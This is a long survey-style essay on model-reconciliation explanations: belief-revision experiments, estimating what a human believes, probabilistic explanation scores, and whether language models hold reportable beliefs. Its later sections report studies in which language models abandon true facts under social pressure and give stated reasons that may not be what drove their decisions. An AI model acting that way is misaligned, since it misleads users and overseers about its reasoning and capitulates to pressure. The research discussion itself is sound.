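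Vacuity keeps all the old beliefs in place, but only if the explanation doesn't conflict with them. Suppose a driver has a thousand beliefs about the roads. If an explanation contradicts one of them, the definition allows her to lose the other 999 too. Hansson's core-retainment postulate would prevent this, because it lets a belief base lose only statements that contribute to the conflict. But Vasileiou and Yeoh regard the postulate as an expression of the minimalism they reject.

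They say the person's earlier beliefs, scepticism and openness to new information should guide the choice, but they leave the details to future work. Without those details, the operator rules out only two outcomes, a contradictory belief base and a rejected explanandum. It is therefore compatible with almost anything people do, which makes it hard to test.

### What people give up

Vasileiou and Yeoh report two experiments with problems of three types:

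- Type I has one rule and one fact. "If a drink contains sugar, then it gives you energy. This drink contains sugar." The news is that the drink gives you no energy.
- Type II has two rules and one fact. Very loud music makes conversation difficult, very loud music makes the neighbours complain, and the music was loud. The news is that the neighbours did not complain.
- Type III has the same form, but the news contradicts both rules. Striking a match produces light and smoke, and Mary struck a match, but there was neither light nor smoke.

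In the first experiment, 62 people recruited online explained nine such contradictions in their own words. The researchers could classify 499 of the answers. In 416 of them (83%), people questioned a rule, usually by naming a circumstance in which it fails, which psychologists call a disabling condition. In the other 83, they questioned the fact, for example whether the drink contained sugar.

In the second experiment, 60 other people received a disabling condition as the explanation, such as the neighbours being away on holiday. They then decided whether to keep, discard or alter each statement. This experiment used only Types II and III. In 289 of the 313 classified answers (92%), people changed a rule or several statements together.

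Vasileiou and Yeoh scored these majority choices as non-minimal revisions because a rule covers many cases. Someone who gives up the rule loses predictions about every other sugary drink, whereas the fact concerns only this one. That is one way to define a small change, but by their own measure of belief change, applied to the statements people actually saw, giving up the rule is a smaller change than giving up the fact.

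| Problem | Belief change if the contradicted rules go | Belief change if the fact goes | Answers that questioned a rule (first experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 0.67 | 1.00 | 82% |
| Type II | 0.50 | 1.00 | 87% |
| Type III | 0.80 | 1.00 | 81% |

Giving up the fact changes more beliefs than giving up the rule, because the opposite of the fact then follows. Suppose someone believes that the music was very loud and that very loud music always makes the neighbours complain, then learns that the neighbours didn't complain. If they keep the rule, it follows that the music wasn't very loud, and their belief that conversation was difficult loses its support as well. Giving up the rule would let them keep their other beliefs.

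These answers don't conflict with the 2024 dialogue update either. Dropping the contradicted rule is subset-minimal in Types I and II. Dropping both rules is subset-minimal in Type III, even though dropping a single fact would also have been enough. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) concede that rejecting the rule and rejecting the fact would be equally valid under kernel revision, and that their notion of minimality is not the classical one.

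The scoring also does not distinguish between discarding a rule and adding an exception to it. A person who writes "loud music makes the neighbours complain, unless they are away" has kept nearly everything she believed. Vasileiou and Yeoh say their results refute the idea, which Kern-Isberner developed in 2002, that revision should preserve conditional beliefs. That conclusion is too strong for people who only added an exception.

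The number of changes people made is better evidence against minimal revision. In Type II problems, one change is enough to restore consistency, yet people in the second experiment made 1.71 on average. (The paper's text gives 1.65, but the 1.71 in its table fits the overall average of 1.88.) Some people evidently changed a statement that the new information did not contradict.

Other features of the design limit what we can conclude from the experiments about explanations from an AI system. The statements came from unnamed speakers, so participants were choosing which speaker to doubt, with none of their own beliefs at stake. In the first experiment, they read that the news was certainly true and then answered a question such as "Why did the neighbors not complain?", which encourages people to name a disabling condition. In the second, the researchers said that the explanation came from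 a trustworthy source so that participants would not discard it. But discarding it was the one response that would have contradicted the explanation-guided operator and supported the rule that lets a person reject the explanation.

The published p-value for the first experiment, about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰, matches the result of treating all 499 answers as independent. Because each person gave up to nine answers, this p-value exaggerates the certainty, although the majority is large enough that a more careful analysis would probably still show it.

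### The 2025 studies

The 2025 paper reports three experiments, but they do not all add new evidence.

| Experiment | Participants | Classified answers | Scored as non-minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first: people write explanations | 62 | 499 | 416 (83%) |
| 2024, second: people receive explanations | 60 | 313 | 289 (92%) |
| 2025, first: people write explanations | 62 | 499 | 416 (83%) |
| 2025, second: people receive explanations | 60 | 483 | 413 (86%) |
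| 2025, third: rules split into instances | 60 | 472 | 317 (67%) |

The first experiment has the same counts for every type of problem in both papers, so it is evidently the same experiment. The second experiment in the 2025 paper includes Type I problems, unlike the earlier one, and has different counts for Types II and III. The 2025 paper does not say whether the researchers recruited new people or reanalysed old answers, so it is unclear whether the second experiment is an independent replication.

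The third experiment is new and has a fairer design. The researchers replaced each general rule with specific instances, such as "if orange juice contains sugar, then orange juice gives Tom energy", with matching statements for cola and for a second person, Sarah. They also dropped the distinction between rules and facts and counted a revision as non-minimal only if it changed more statements than consistency required. By this standard, 67% of the classified answers were still non-minimal. One change was enough in Types I and II, but people made 2.14 and 2.87 on average. In Type III, where the researchers set the limit at two, people averaged 3.81.

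The explanations may account for many of the extra changes. In the orange juice problem, readers learn that the juice gave Tom no energy, and the explanation is that sugary drinks may not give energy to people with metabolic disorders. A reader will naturally conclude that Tom has such a disorder and that cola will not give him energy either. She therefore has reason to change both statements about Tom and leave Sarah's alone. In one Type III problem, Patrick stayed calm during a speech because he had practised stress management. This gives readers a reason to doubt all four statements about his nerves, including those about interviews. The observed averages of 2.14 and 3.81 are close to two and four, although averages cannot show which statements people changed.

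On this reading, people gave up only the beliefs they had to. They had concluded from the explanation that Tom has a disorder, and this conclusion contradicted more of their beliefs than the news alone did. A minimal update would make the same changes if the system added that conclusion to the human's base. The experiments would then support Vasileiou and Yeoh's view that explanations guide revision, but not their decision to abandon minimal change.

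Both papers take their problem types from psychology studies by Elio and Pelletier (1997), Politzer and Carles (2001), and Byrne and Walsh (2002), and the first experiment's scoring follows Byrne and Walsh. The papers also cite Philip Johnson-Laird and others for the claim that people faced with a contradiction look for an explanation before they revise anything. The preference for questioning rules was therefore already established, and the newer studies reproduce it with similar materials. Both the old and new materials use everyday rules to which anyone can think of exceptions. A driver's belief that the bridge is open concerns a plain fact, so she can't save it by adding an exception.

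### How much consistency a person needs

All the rules compared require the human's beliefs to end up fully consistent. The experiments can't show whether people require this of themselves, because the researchers excluded answers that left the contradiction in place. In the third experiment of 2025, they excluded 68 of 540 answers for this reason, or about one in eight.

Some of those 68 answers may have been sensible. In ordinary English, "if people are nervous, their hands shake" allows for exceptions, so a person can keep it and still accept that Patrick's hands were steady. The contradiction appears only when a researcher translates the sentence into classical logic, and a human model that used defaults instead would not need repair.

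Full consistency is also hard to compute. Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids a steep rise in computing time in the worst case. They add that repairing one part of a belief base can leave hidden conflicts in another. A person with many thousands of beliefs cannot check them all against each other whenever she hears something new, and a system that assumes she has will sometimes be wrong about what she believes.

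In classical logic, requiring consistent beliefs has a clear purpose, because an inconsistent base entails every statement. People don't reason like this. A driver with contradictory beliefs about the ferry timetable does not conclude from them that she should take the detour. For an explanation, it seems enough to resolve the conflicts that involve the explanation's own statements, and kernels are a convenient way of finding these. The driver can't be left believing both that the bridge is closed and that it is open, since she might act on either belief at the next junction. Her beliefs about the ferry can stay inconsistent until she needs to take it.

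### An experiment that could decide between the rules

To test the rules against each other, researchers would need a case in which the rules lead to different predictions, and participants who are free to follow any of them. Alice's case could work with a few changes. Participants would first learn about Charlie and Diana, so that they had beliefs of their own to defend. Three groups would then hear that Charlie sleeps well. The first would hear nothing else, the second would also hear that he taught himself a coping strategy, and the third would also hear that he learned one on a course that Diana attended too.

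The kernel rule and the 2024 update predict that everyone will still expect Diana to have insomnia, unless the system expands the explanation to include what people infer from it. Under the explanation-guided operator, people in both groups that receive an explanation may drop this belief. If people drop it only after hearing about the course, then what they give up depends on how broadly the explanation applies, which none of the four definitions compared accounts for.

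The experiment should also vary the source of the explanation, with some participants hearing it from someone reliable and others from someone with a record of mistakes. All of them could reject the explanation, and frequent rejection would count against every rule in the comparison except that of Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari. The experiment could also present two of a participant's beliefs either in one sentence or as separate reports, to test whether people's revisions depend on the form of their beliefs, as belief bases imply. The researchers should ask participants both which statements they would keep and what they now expect of Charlie and Diana, and should count contradictory answers with the rest.

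## Whether the system can know what the human believes

Researchers can ask participants what they believe, or give them the beliefs in advance, as in the truck study. A navigation system can rarely do either, so the guarantees of the planning and logical theories apply only to its estimate of the driver's beliefs, which may be wrong.

Suppose the route over the bridge takes 10 minutes, the ferry 20 and the detour 30. The bridge is closed and the ferry is out of service, so the detour is the fastest route left. Three drivers are wrong about this in different ways. The table shows which route each would consider fastest after hearing one or both of the facts.

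| What the driver believes | Before any message | After "the bridge is closed" | After "the ferry is not running" | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge open, ferry not running | bridge | detour | bridge | detour |
| bridge open, ferry running | bridge | ferry | bridge | detour |
| bridge closed, ferry running | ferry | ferry | detour | detour |

If the system assumes that every driver holds the beliefs in the top row, its smallest explanation is "the bridge is closed". A driver who also believes the ferry is running will now expect to take it, so the detour still looks like a mistake to her. A driver who already knew about the bridge may suspect that the system has misunderstood her question. In both cases the message is true and the system calculated it correctly, but it started from a wrong estimate of what the driver believes.

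Even when the human points to the decision that puzzles her, the system may not know which of her beliefs to correct. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, describe a warehouse robot that interrupts its deliveries to visit a docking station. When a new employee asks why, the robot replies that the station recharges its battery. If she wrongly thinks the battery is full, she is as confused as before.

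### Explanations that cover several possible humans

In 2018, Sarath Sreedharan, Subbarao Kambhampati and others gave the system a set of possible human models instead of a single one. An explanation that works for every model in the set also works for the real person if the set includes her model. For the drivers in the table, that explanation consists of both facts, so two of the three hear something they already know.

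Sreedharan and colleagues point out that this approach requires the system to either ask the person many questions or tell her a great deal. If it is unsure about ten independent facts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models, and it may need ten yes-or-no questions to find the right one. A message that works for all 1,024 may have to include all ten facts, which makes the explanation a soliloquy again. The system can save effort by asking only about beliefs that affect the message. For the three drivers, "Do you think the ferry is running?" is enough. Anyone who says no needs only the fact about the bridge, and the system can tell the others both facts.

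Monotonic explanations already provide part of this protection. They remain valid whatever the human learns later, so they also remain valid if she already knows more than the system assumed. They don't help if she holds a false belief that the system never considered, such as that a new tunnel has opened. A set of candidate models has the same weakness unless at least one of the models includes the tunnel.

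### Learning from reactions

The 2019 method does without a description of the human's beliefs. The system learns to predict whether a person will find a step in the robot's behaviour sensible, given the messages she has received. It then picks the messages that minimise

cost of the messages + α × number of steps that still seem wrong

where α sets the price of leaving a step unexplained.

To test this on people, Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 45 participants online and showed them the warehouse robot carrying a fragile box. The robot had a full battery but still had to visit the station, because fragile boxes need an inspection there. Everyone read the same instructions and took a short test, so that they started with similar beliefs. They then judged the robot's steps in eight runs. After the first run, they began to receive messages in random order from a list of seven.

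The researchers excluded seven people who saw nothing odd in the first run, which came without an explanation. They trained a decision tree, a simple model that classifies cases through a series of questions, on the answers of the other 38. Its average score was 0.935 in cross-validation, a method that repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The score is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often participants called a step sensible. If they nearly always did, a model that always gave this answer would also score well.

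The trained model's prediction about one message is more informative. Formally, two facts are needed to justify the robot's visit to the station: the box is fragile, and fragile boxes need an inspection. The model predicted that the second fact alone would be enough. People apparently guessed that the box was fragile, since the robot would otherwise have had no reason to go. This guess doesn't follow logically from anything they had heard, so a theory based on entailment would not predict it.

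The method assumes that future users will react like past ones. The study was designed so that this held, but among the three drivers the same message satisfies one and leaves two puzzled, so a model trained on all three together would fit none of them well. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting users into types and inferring a new user's type from her reactions. The system would again choose from a set of candidates, but this set would be learned from data. The method also doesn't require the messages to be true, which matters for distinguishing explanation from persuasion.

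### A probability for every situation

*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* represents the human's beliefs as a probability distribution over situations. Each statement in her base has a weight, and a higher weight means more certainty. To find the probability of a situation, the system adds up the weights of the statements that are true in it, takes the exponential of the sum, and divides by the total of these exponentials for all situations.

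The paper works through an abstract example that can also be about the bridge:

KBa = {closed, closed → detour, Sunday}
KBh = {Sunday (weight 2), Sunday → ¬closed (weight 2)}
φ = detour

The driver is fairly sure that it is Sunday and that the bridge is never closed on Sundays. The system agrees about the day but knows that the bridge is closed.

| closed | Sunday | Sum of weights | Exponential | Probability |
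|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 2 | 7.4 | 0.096 |
| true | false | 2 | 7.4 | 0.096 |
| false | true | 4 | 54.6 | 0.711 |
| false | false | 2 | 7.4 | 0.096 |

Her base contains nothing about the detour, so each row divides equally between situations where "detour" is true and situations where it is false. The probability of "detour", P(detour), is therefore 0.5.

As in the work on answer set programs, an explanation is a pair ⟨ε+, ε−⟩, with the statements to add in ε+ and those to withdraw in ε−. The pair has to meet two conditions, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

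- P(φ | ε+) > P(φ). The added statements make the conclusion more probable.
- P(ε+ | ¬ε−) > P(ε+). The added statements become more probable if the withdrawn ones are false.

In the example, ε+ is {closed, closed → detour} and ε− is {Sunday → ¬closed}. Three probabilities are needed:

1. P(ε+) = 0.096. Both added statements are true only if the bridge is closed and the detour is right, which covers half of each of the first two rows.
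2. P(detour | ε+) = 1, because ε+ entails "detour".
3. P(ε+ | ¬ε−) = 0.5. If the Sunday rule is false, it is Sunday and the bridge is closed. That is the first row, and "detour" is true in half of it.

Explanatory gain measures how much both probabilities rise:

G = log₂ [P(φ | ε+) / P(φ)] + log₂ [P(ε+ | ¬ε−) / P(ε+)]
 = log₂ (1 / 0.5) + log₂ (0.5 / 0.096) = 1 + 2.38 = 3.38

Explanatory power also takes into account how probable the statements were to begin with. A constant γ between 0 and 1 sets the importance of this part, and the example uses 0.5:

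EP = G + γ · [P(ε+) + P(ε−)] = 3.38 + 0.5 · (0.096 + 0.904) = 3.88

The paper gives 3.47 and 3.96 because it rounds 0.096 down to 0.09 before taking the logarithm.

The gain overstates the effect of withdrawing the rule. A driver who merely gives up "the bridge is never closed on Sundays" has no opinion about whether the bridge is closed, so P(ε+) rises only to 0.25. The formula uses 0.5 because it treats the rule as false, which already implies that the bridge is closed. With 0.25, the gain falls to 2.38.

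The score can also favour the less believable of two messages. Suppose the system knows of an accident on the usual road, and has a rule that an accident there means taking the detour. The driver has no opinion on either. The message about the accident contradicts nothing she believes, and she gives it a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.096 for the message about the bridge. But since it requires no withdrawal, the second part of its gain is presumably zero, so its gain is 1 and its power only 1.13. The score therefore ranks the message about the bridge far higher, although the paper's stated aim is to reduce conflict with what the human believes. (The paper's search algorithm doesn't maximise the score. It looks for messages that hold in the most probable situations.)

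A more basic difficulty is that the probabilities can represent either the driver's uncertainty about whether the bridge is open or the system's uncertainty about what she believes, and the paper uses both interpretations to motivate them. If P(closed) is 0.19, the driver may have mild doubts about the bridge, or she may belong to a group in which about a fifth of drivers are certain it is closed and the rest are certain it is open. A doubtful driver needs evidence, but the system would do better to first ask a driver from the mixed group what she believes. A single distribution over situations cannot distinguish the two cases.

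The system also has to acquire the distribution, a problem the paper leaves to future work by assuming that the distribution is available in advance. In the experiments, the researchers made the human bases by copying the system's base and deleting or altering some of the formulas, and they assigned the weights at random. The algorithm found an explanation within 500 seconds for 28 of 37 planning problems when the copies lacked 10% of the formulas, and for 24 of 37 when they lacked half. These figures measure computing time, and no people took part in the experiments.

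An earlier paper by Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, *Explanations as Model Reconciliation via Probabilistic Logical Reasoning*, presents a method for finding the shortest explanation that raises the human's belief in a conclusion to a chosen level. If the explanation entails the conclusion, the chosen level makes no difference, because the update treats the explanation as certain and so raises the human's belief to 1. Vasileiou and colleagues call learning the human's beliefs the biggest challenge for their approach, and suggest that repeated exchanges might help.

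### What a question reveals

The assistive robot that Besch and colleagues presented in January 2026 gets its estimate from the user's question. Someone who asks "Why can't you grasp the purple mug?" probably thinks that there is a purple mug within view and that the robot could pick it up. The robot doesn't need a full model of her beliefs, only the assumption behind her question that its own data contradict. A language model picks out the action and the object in the question and compares them with the robot's data in four steps:

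| Check | Result that ends the search | Example of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object in the robot's database? | no | The robot doesn't know what a pineapple is. |
| Is the action possible now? | yes | The robot can grasp the apple after all. |
| Has the robot located the object? | no | The robot sees no purple mug. |
| Is an unmet precondition blocking the action? | yes | The robot must be holding the bottle before it can pour. |

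If no precondition is blocking the action, the robot concludes that it was never trained to do it, for example to cut an apple.

The researchers evaluated the method on 40 prepared episodes, each with a photograph, the robot's record of the scene and a user's question. They ran every episode three times, and one researcher and a language model marked the answers. The robot's explanations were correct in all runs about objects it had not located (13 episodes) and in 78.8% of runs about unmet preconditions (11 episodes). Its suggestions for fixing a failure to locate an object were correct in 78.1% of runs (16 episodes). Many of the errors came from odd names in the database. The kitchen cabinet, for example, was named "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an Ikea bag. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised accuracy on preconditions to 92.4%. A model that saw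 only the photograph and some general background did much worse on all three tasks.

These percentages measure how well the system finds the relevant fact in its own records. The researchers wrote the correct answers in advance, so the test didn't check what any user believed. A user might already know that the mug is out of view and want to know where to move the wheelchair. The researchers say a user study would be a suitable next step.

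The approach also depends on questions that reveal a specific assumption, as "Why can't you open the drawer?" does. "Why are we taking the detour?" shows only that the driver thinks another route is better, and all three drivers in the opening example could ask it. Besch and colleagues leave explanations of why a plan is best to future work, but the planning theory was built for that case.

### What a person has heard

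A system could also estimate a person's beliefs from the information that has reached her. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) develop a theory in which beliefs depend on what someone heard, in what order, from whom, and how much she trusts the source. They illustrate it with a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam, who cannot see inside, will believe the label unless a friend she trusts has already told her to ignore it because the bag contains popcorn. In 2023 tests, some language models still answered that Sam would believe the bag contained chocolate, even when her friend had told her this.

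In the theory, an observer thinks of possible explanations for a person's behaviour and gives each a fit between 0 and 1. Overall confidence after several candidates is

C = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) …

where f₁ is the fit of the first candidate, f₂ of the second, and so on. Suppose a driver ignores the turn-off. She may think the bridge is open, or she may be heading for the ferry, whose dock is on the same road. If both candidates have a fit of 0.8, confidence is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, although the observer has no idea which is right. Gurney and Marsella acknowledge this, and say that high confidence means only that the behaviour makes sense, so a system that used this number to decide whether to ask the driver a question would often fail to ask.

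The theory does not cover how accurately people or machines infer beliefs, and applying it requires a record of what the person has heard. A navigation system has a record of the warnings it has displayed, but not of what the driver heard on the radio. The system can fill some of these gaps through conversation, if it follows the conversation better than Llama 3.1 did in the 2025 study of explanation dialogues.

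### Reports for an unknown reader

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (August 2026) avoids modelling the recipient, partly for practical reasons and partly because nobody can verify a report that depends on an uncheckable estimate of what the recipient believes. It therefore compares reports with the actual state of the task.

Thirteen students played a hospital-like computer game for ten minutes, with a two-minute memory test in the middle. They fetched items for five patients and carried messages between characters, and could not finish in time. Each then had five minutes to write a report for a successor. The game logged movements and deliveries but not conversations, and neither the log nor the report contained everything.

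The system extracts facts from both sources, marks where they agree or conflict, removes outdated facts, and has a language model write a new report. The researchers compared this with giving a language model both sources directly. They scored each report by how much searching it would leave to a successor, plus three times the estimated harm from acting on its false statements. Lower scores are better, and the figures are medians.

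| Report | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|
| the player's own report | 1,150.5 (no language model) | not applicable |
| log only, step-by-step method | 274.7 | not tested |
| both sources, step-by-step method | 370.2 | 233.2 |
| both sources, given directly to the model | 773.2 | 203.2 |

With the older model, the step-by-step method did much better than the direct one because it passed on far less false information. With the newer model, the direct method saved the most search effort and introduced no more false information than the step-by-step method. The paper reports this result, but its discussion still calls the comparison untested. Its conclusions about the value of the step-by-step method therefore apply mainly to weaker models, although the method also records where each fact came from.

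The study still uses a human model, in effect one with an empty belief base. The researchers told players to assume that the successor knew nothing about the game, and the study's score measures how much effort a report would save someone who had to search blindly. Assuming no knowledge is sensible when the reader is unknown, but a successor who had already played the game would find much of the report redundant. The players also wrote for a beginner. On average, 35% of the clauses in their reports gave advice, such as to concentrate on one patient at a time, but the score ignores advice.

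No successor read any of the reports, so the study cannot show how much the missing estimate matters. The argument that nobody could check such an estimate holds only while the player is writing the report. Afterwards, researchers could ask the successor what she had known and watch how she carried on.

### The right beliefs without the conclusion

An accurate human model can still lead the system to send the wrong message if the person doesn't draw the conclusions that follow from her beliefs. Suppose a driver knows that it is 8:00, that the ferry sails at 8:40, that the dock is 25 minutes away, and that check-in closes 20 minutes before departure. She would arrive at 8:25, five minutes after check-in closes, but she hasn't worked this out and wonders why the system isn't sending her to the ferry. Her beliefs and the system's agree on every point, so the smallest correction is no message.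 She needs to be told that she would miss check-in, but this adds nothing to her belief set because it already follows from what she believes.

Chakraborti and colleagues call this kind of help inference reconciliation. The form it takes depends on the person's question:

| Question | Kind of help |
|---|---|
| Why is this step in the plan? | a chain from the step to the goal, showing what each action makes possible |
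| Why not another plan? | an example of a plan that meets her demand, to compare with the system's |
| Why is there no solution? | a change that would make the task solvable, or a simpler version that is still unsolvable |

In a chain for Fetch, tucking the arm would let the robot move, and moving would get the block to where the robot must put it down. The survey also mentions formal proofs that a task has no solution, but these can be so complicated that they are useful mainly to the system's builders.

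The driver who misses the ferry and a driver who doesn't know when check-in closes may ask the same question. To tell them apart, the system could ask when check-in closes. A driver who answers correctly needs help with the arithmetic, and one who can't needs to be told the time. The method that learns from reactions could cover both cases, since it predicts whether a message will help without determining why. But Sreedharan and colleagues note that it is unclear how a system could generate messages about inferences automatically, whereas it can take messages about facts from its own model.

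### How good a human model has to be

A human model can contain many errors and still lead to the right message. The drivers' beliefs about the bridge and the ferry matter, but the model can be wrong about what they think of roads at the other end of the country. How accurate the model must be on the points that matter depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Suppose a driver is wrong about either the bridge or the ferry, but not both, and the system doesn't know which. It can state both facts, which always works, or guess and state only one. Guessing spares her one fact each time but fails whenever the guess is wrong. If a failed explanation is as bad for her as hearing ten unnecessary facts, guessing is worthwhile only if the system is wrong less than one time in ten. In its harder tests, the robot was wrong about one time in five before the researchers added the dictionary, and those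 tests didn't measure what users believed.

A suitable experiment would have the system predict each participant's answers to questions about the relevant facts, and then ask the participants those questions. The predictions should be more accurate than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer to each question. If the system uses probabilities, participants should hold about 80% of the beliefs to which it assigns a probability of 0.8.

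The researchers would then randomly assign each participant one of three explanations: one computed from the system's estimate of their beliefs, one computed from their actual answers, or a standard message that is the same for everyone. Afterwards, participants would say which route is fastest and, separately, whether they believe each fact in the message. The human model is good enough if explanations based on it work about as well as those based on people's own answers, and either work better than the standard message or work equally well and are shorter. Participants who believe the facts but still choose the wrong route are making an inference error, which a better estimate of their beliefs would not fix. Another group should receive the estimated and standard explanations without answering any questions first, because asking a driver about the ferry may make her think of it.

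## Whether an AI system has beliefs it can report, and whether they deserve to prevail

An accurate estimate of the driver's beliefs is useful only if the system has its own beliefs to compare with them. A planner has them in its database, which contains "closed" and "closed → detour", and it computes the route from these entries. If an engineer changes "closed" to "open" and reruns the planner, the route goes over the bridge. So the statements in the explanation are the ones that produced the decision.

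A language model has no such list. It consists of billions of numerical weights and writes text by repeatedly calculating what is likely to come next. If it recommends the detour and adds "because the bridge is closed", it generates that reason by the same process. The stated reason may not be what led to the recommendation, and the logical theory does not rule this out. Its definition of a support requires only that the statements belong to KBa and entail the conclusion, whether or not the system used them to reach it.

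### What a belief base would require

Philosophers set different standards for belief. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural definition from Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a language model believes P if, when asked, it consistently answers P or something that fits with P. On the interpretationist view of Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *Are language models rational?* (2024) objects that a system can carry information about the world without believing anything, since many representations aren't beliefs even in a human mind. For example, a driver who imagines that a bridge is open represents it as open without believing that it is.

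Explaining the detour doesn't require settling this debate. It requires a statement that the language model reports reliably and that had a role in the decision. That comes to three conditions:

| Condition | How a navigation system could fail it |
|---|---|
| Its answers are stable across wordings and contexts. | It says the bridge is closed, but says it is open if the question begins with a remark about tourists. |
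| Related answers are consistent. | It says the bridge is closed and also that the drive across it takes ten minutes today. |
| An internal state tracks the statement and drives behaviour. | It says the bridge is closed, but would recommend the detour even if it were open. |

### Stable answers

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, describe a language model as having a knowledge base with a probability for each way of assigning true or false to its statements. They think of the model as holding a mixture of views rather than a single coherent one. They measure how much its answers to a question change when a neutral sentence comes before the question, because nobody can list the views themselves. For example, a question about visitor numbers at Buckingham Palace might follow a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle.

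For each question, they collected 30 answers with added context and 30 without, then checked whether stable answers were more often correct. The table shows averages for 16 language models. A score of 1 means that a measure ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Questions | Stability under added context | Agreement when the same question is repeated | The model's stated confidence |
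|---|---|---|---|
| arithmetic problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.532 |
| short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| high school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.496 |

Stability was slightly better than agreement between repeated answers for telling right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence was almost useless for this.

Misleading context is a harder test. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, retested a language model on 995 questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Its accuracy fell to 33.8% when they added interfering context, such as several other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. But the loss depends heavily on the set-up. In the paper's main tests of social pressure, the same model's accuracy fell by 18 to 29 percentage points.

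It lost fewer points on facts that it could connect with others. The researchers scored each fact by how often the language model answered it and about eight related questions correctly. In the top 35% by this score, accuracy fell by 17.6 points, compared with 28.8 in the bottom 35%. (The score multiplies the results, so a single related question that the language model always gets wrong reduces it to zero.)

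Changing an answer under such pressure isn't always a fault, since hearing several others name a different person gives some reason to reconsider. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to remove that reason by offering language models no evidence. In long conversations, they used appeals to friendship and general scepticism to challenge basic facts such as the roundness of the Earth. Every model they tested abandoned or suspended at least some of these facts at some point, although newer ones resisted longer. The criterion was strict, since giving way in one of five runs was enough, and no humans went through the same conversations.

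### Consistent answers

For a set of beliefs to be coherent, the probabilities of all the alternatives must add up to 1, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), language models often break such rules when researchers ask for each probability in a separate conversation, but the stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation. So if a language model has a belief base, that belief base may belong to a particular conversation, and the driver should ask for reasons in the conversation where she got the recommendation.

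In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad looked for consistency inside 12 open language models released in 2024 and 2025. They used probes, small programs that learn to read a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a network's internal activity. One test compares a claim with the same claim under a condition. In the logic they use, "given that it is raining, the bridge is closed" is true only if the bridge is closed, so the conditional claim can't be more probable than "the bridge is closed".

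At most 0.21% of the statement pairs passed all the tests exactly. Most were close, typically needing a correction of 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability, depending on the subject. Some of these errors may come from the probes.

The researchers also measured each belief's stability, which is the share of statements not rejected by the language model that would leave the belief's probability above a threshold if assumed true. This measure resembles monotonic explanation but is graded. In 30 of 36 comparisons among beliefs of equal probability, the less stable ones moved more on average when a user challenged them. But the effects were small, and only 11 of the 36 were clearly different from zero in that direction.

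Even coherent probabilities are hard to convert into a belief base. Suppose a system lists every statement to which it gives a probability of at least 0.95. If an explanation uses 20 independent statements from the list, each with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The system would then give as its reasons a set of statements of which, by its own estimate, at least one is probably false.

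A language model's answers can also stay consistent while its internal state changes. In twenty questions, a player could switch the secret animal from a cat to a dog and still answer that it is a pet with four legs. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses this game to look for such drift by estimating the model's choice after each turn.

### Reported beliefs and decisions

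The best evidence that language models have something like beliefs comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 prompts about every case, giving a probability for some and a decision for others.

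The researchers then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. They estimated this number from the probability reports and used it to predict the decisions, then estimated it from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. For the most capable language models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Asking directly for the probability just once gave over 90% of this predictive power.

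Some decisions came in three equivalent versions. A bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if she isn't is worth taking when

2p > 1 − p, that is, p > 1/3

where p is the probability that she is ill. Other prompts stated the threshold of one third directly, or said that missing an ill patient was twice as bad as testing a healthy one. The strongest language model used nearly the same threshold each time. Weaker ones often demanded a higher probability when the decision was a bet.

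These results are consistent with the poor performance of stated confidence in the study by Wu and colleagues. A language model's report can predict what the model will do without being a good guide to the truth. An explanation first needs to predict behaviour, and whether the driver should believe the report is a separate question.

A stated belief might still leave out something that influenced the decision. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) examines whether the beliefs language models state account for their decisions. Smolin and Wilder apply a related test to the beliefs they infer. If the decision still helps predict the outcome once the belief is known, the belief leaves out some of the information behind the decision. They found that little was missing for capable language models.

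When Smolin and Wilder had two language models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the resulting probabilities depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. A model's belief forms partly as it reasons, so a fresh copy of the model may not share it.

The study covers one yes-or-no question at a time. An explanation of the detour must also include the rule that links the closure to the route, and predicting decisions from a number doesn't show that the system used such a rule.

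### Looking inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a language model's internal state to count as a belief. The state should be accurate on questions the model ought to get right, coherent, and uniform, meaning that it works the same way for bridges as for medicines. The model also has to use it in producing its output. All four criteria come in degrees, and a model that is accurate on easy questions can still have false beliefs about other things, such as whether a bridge reopened this morning.

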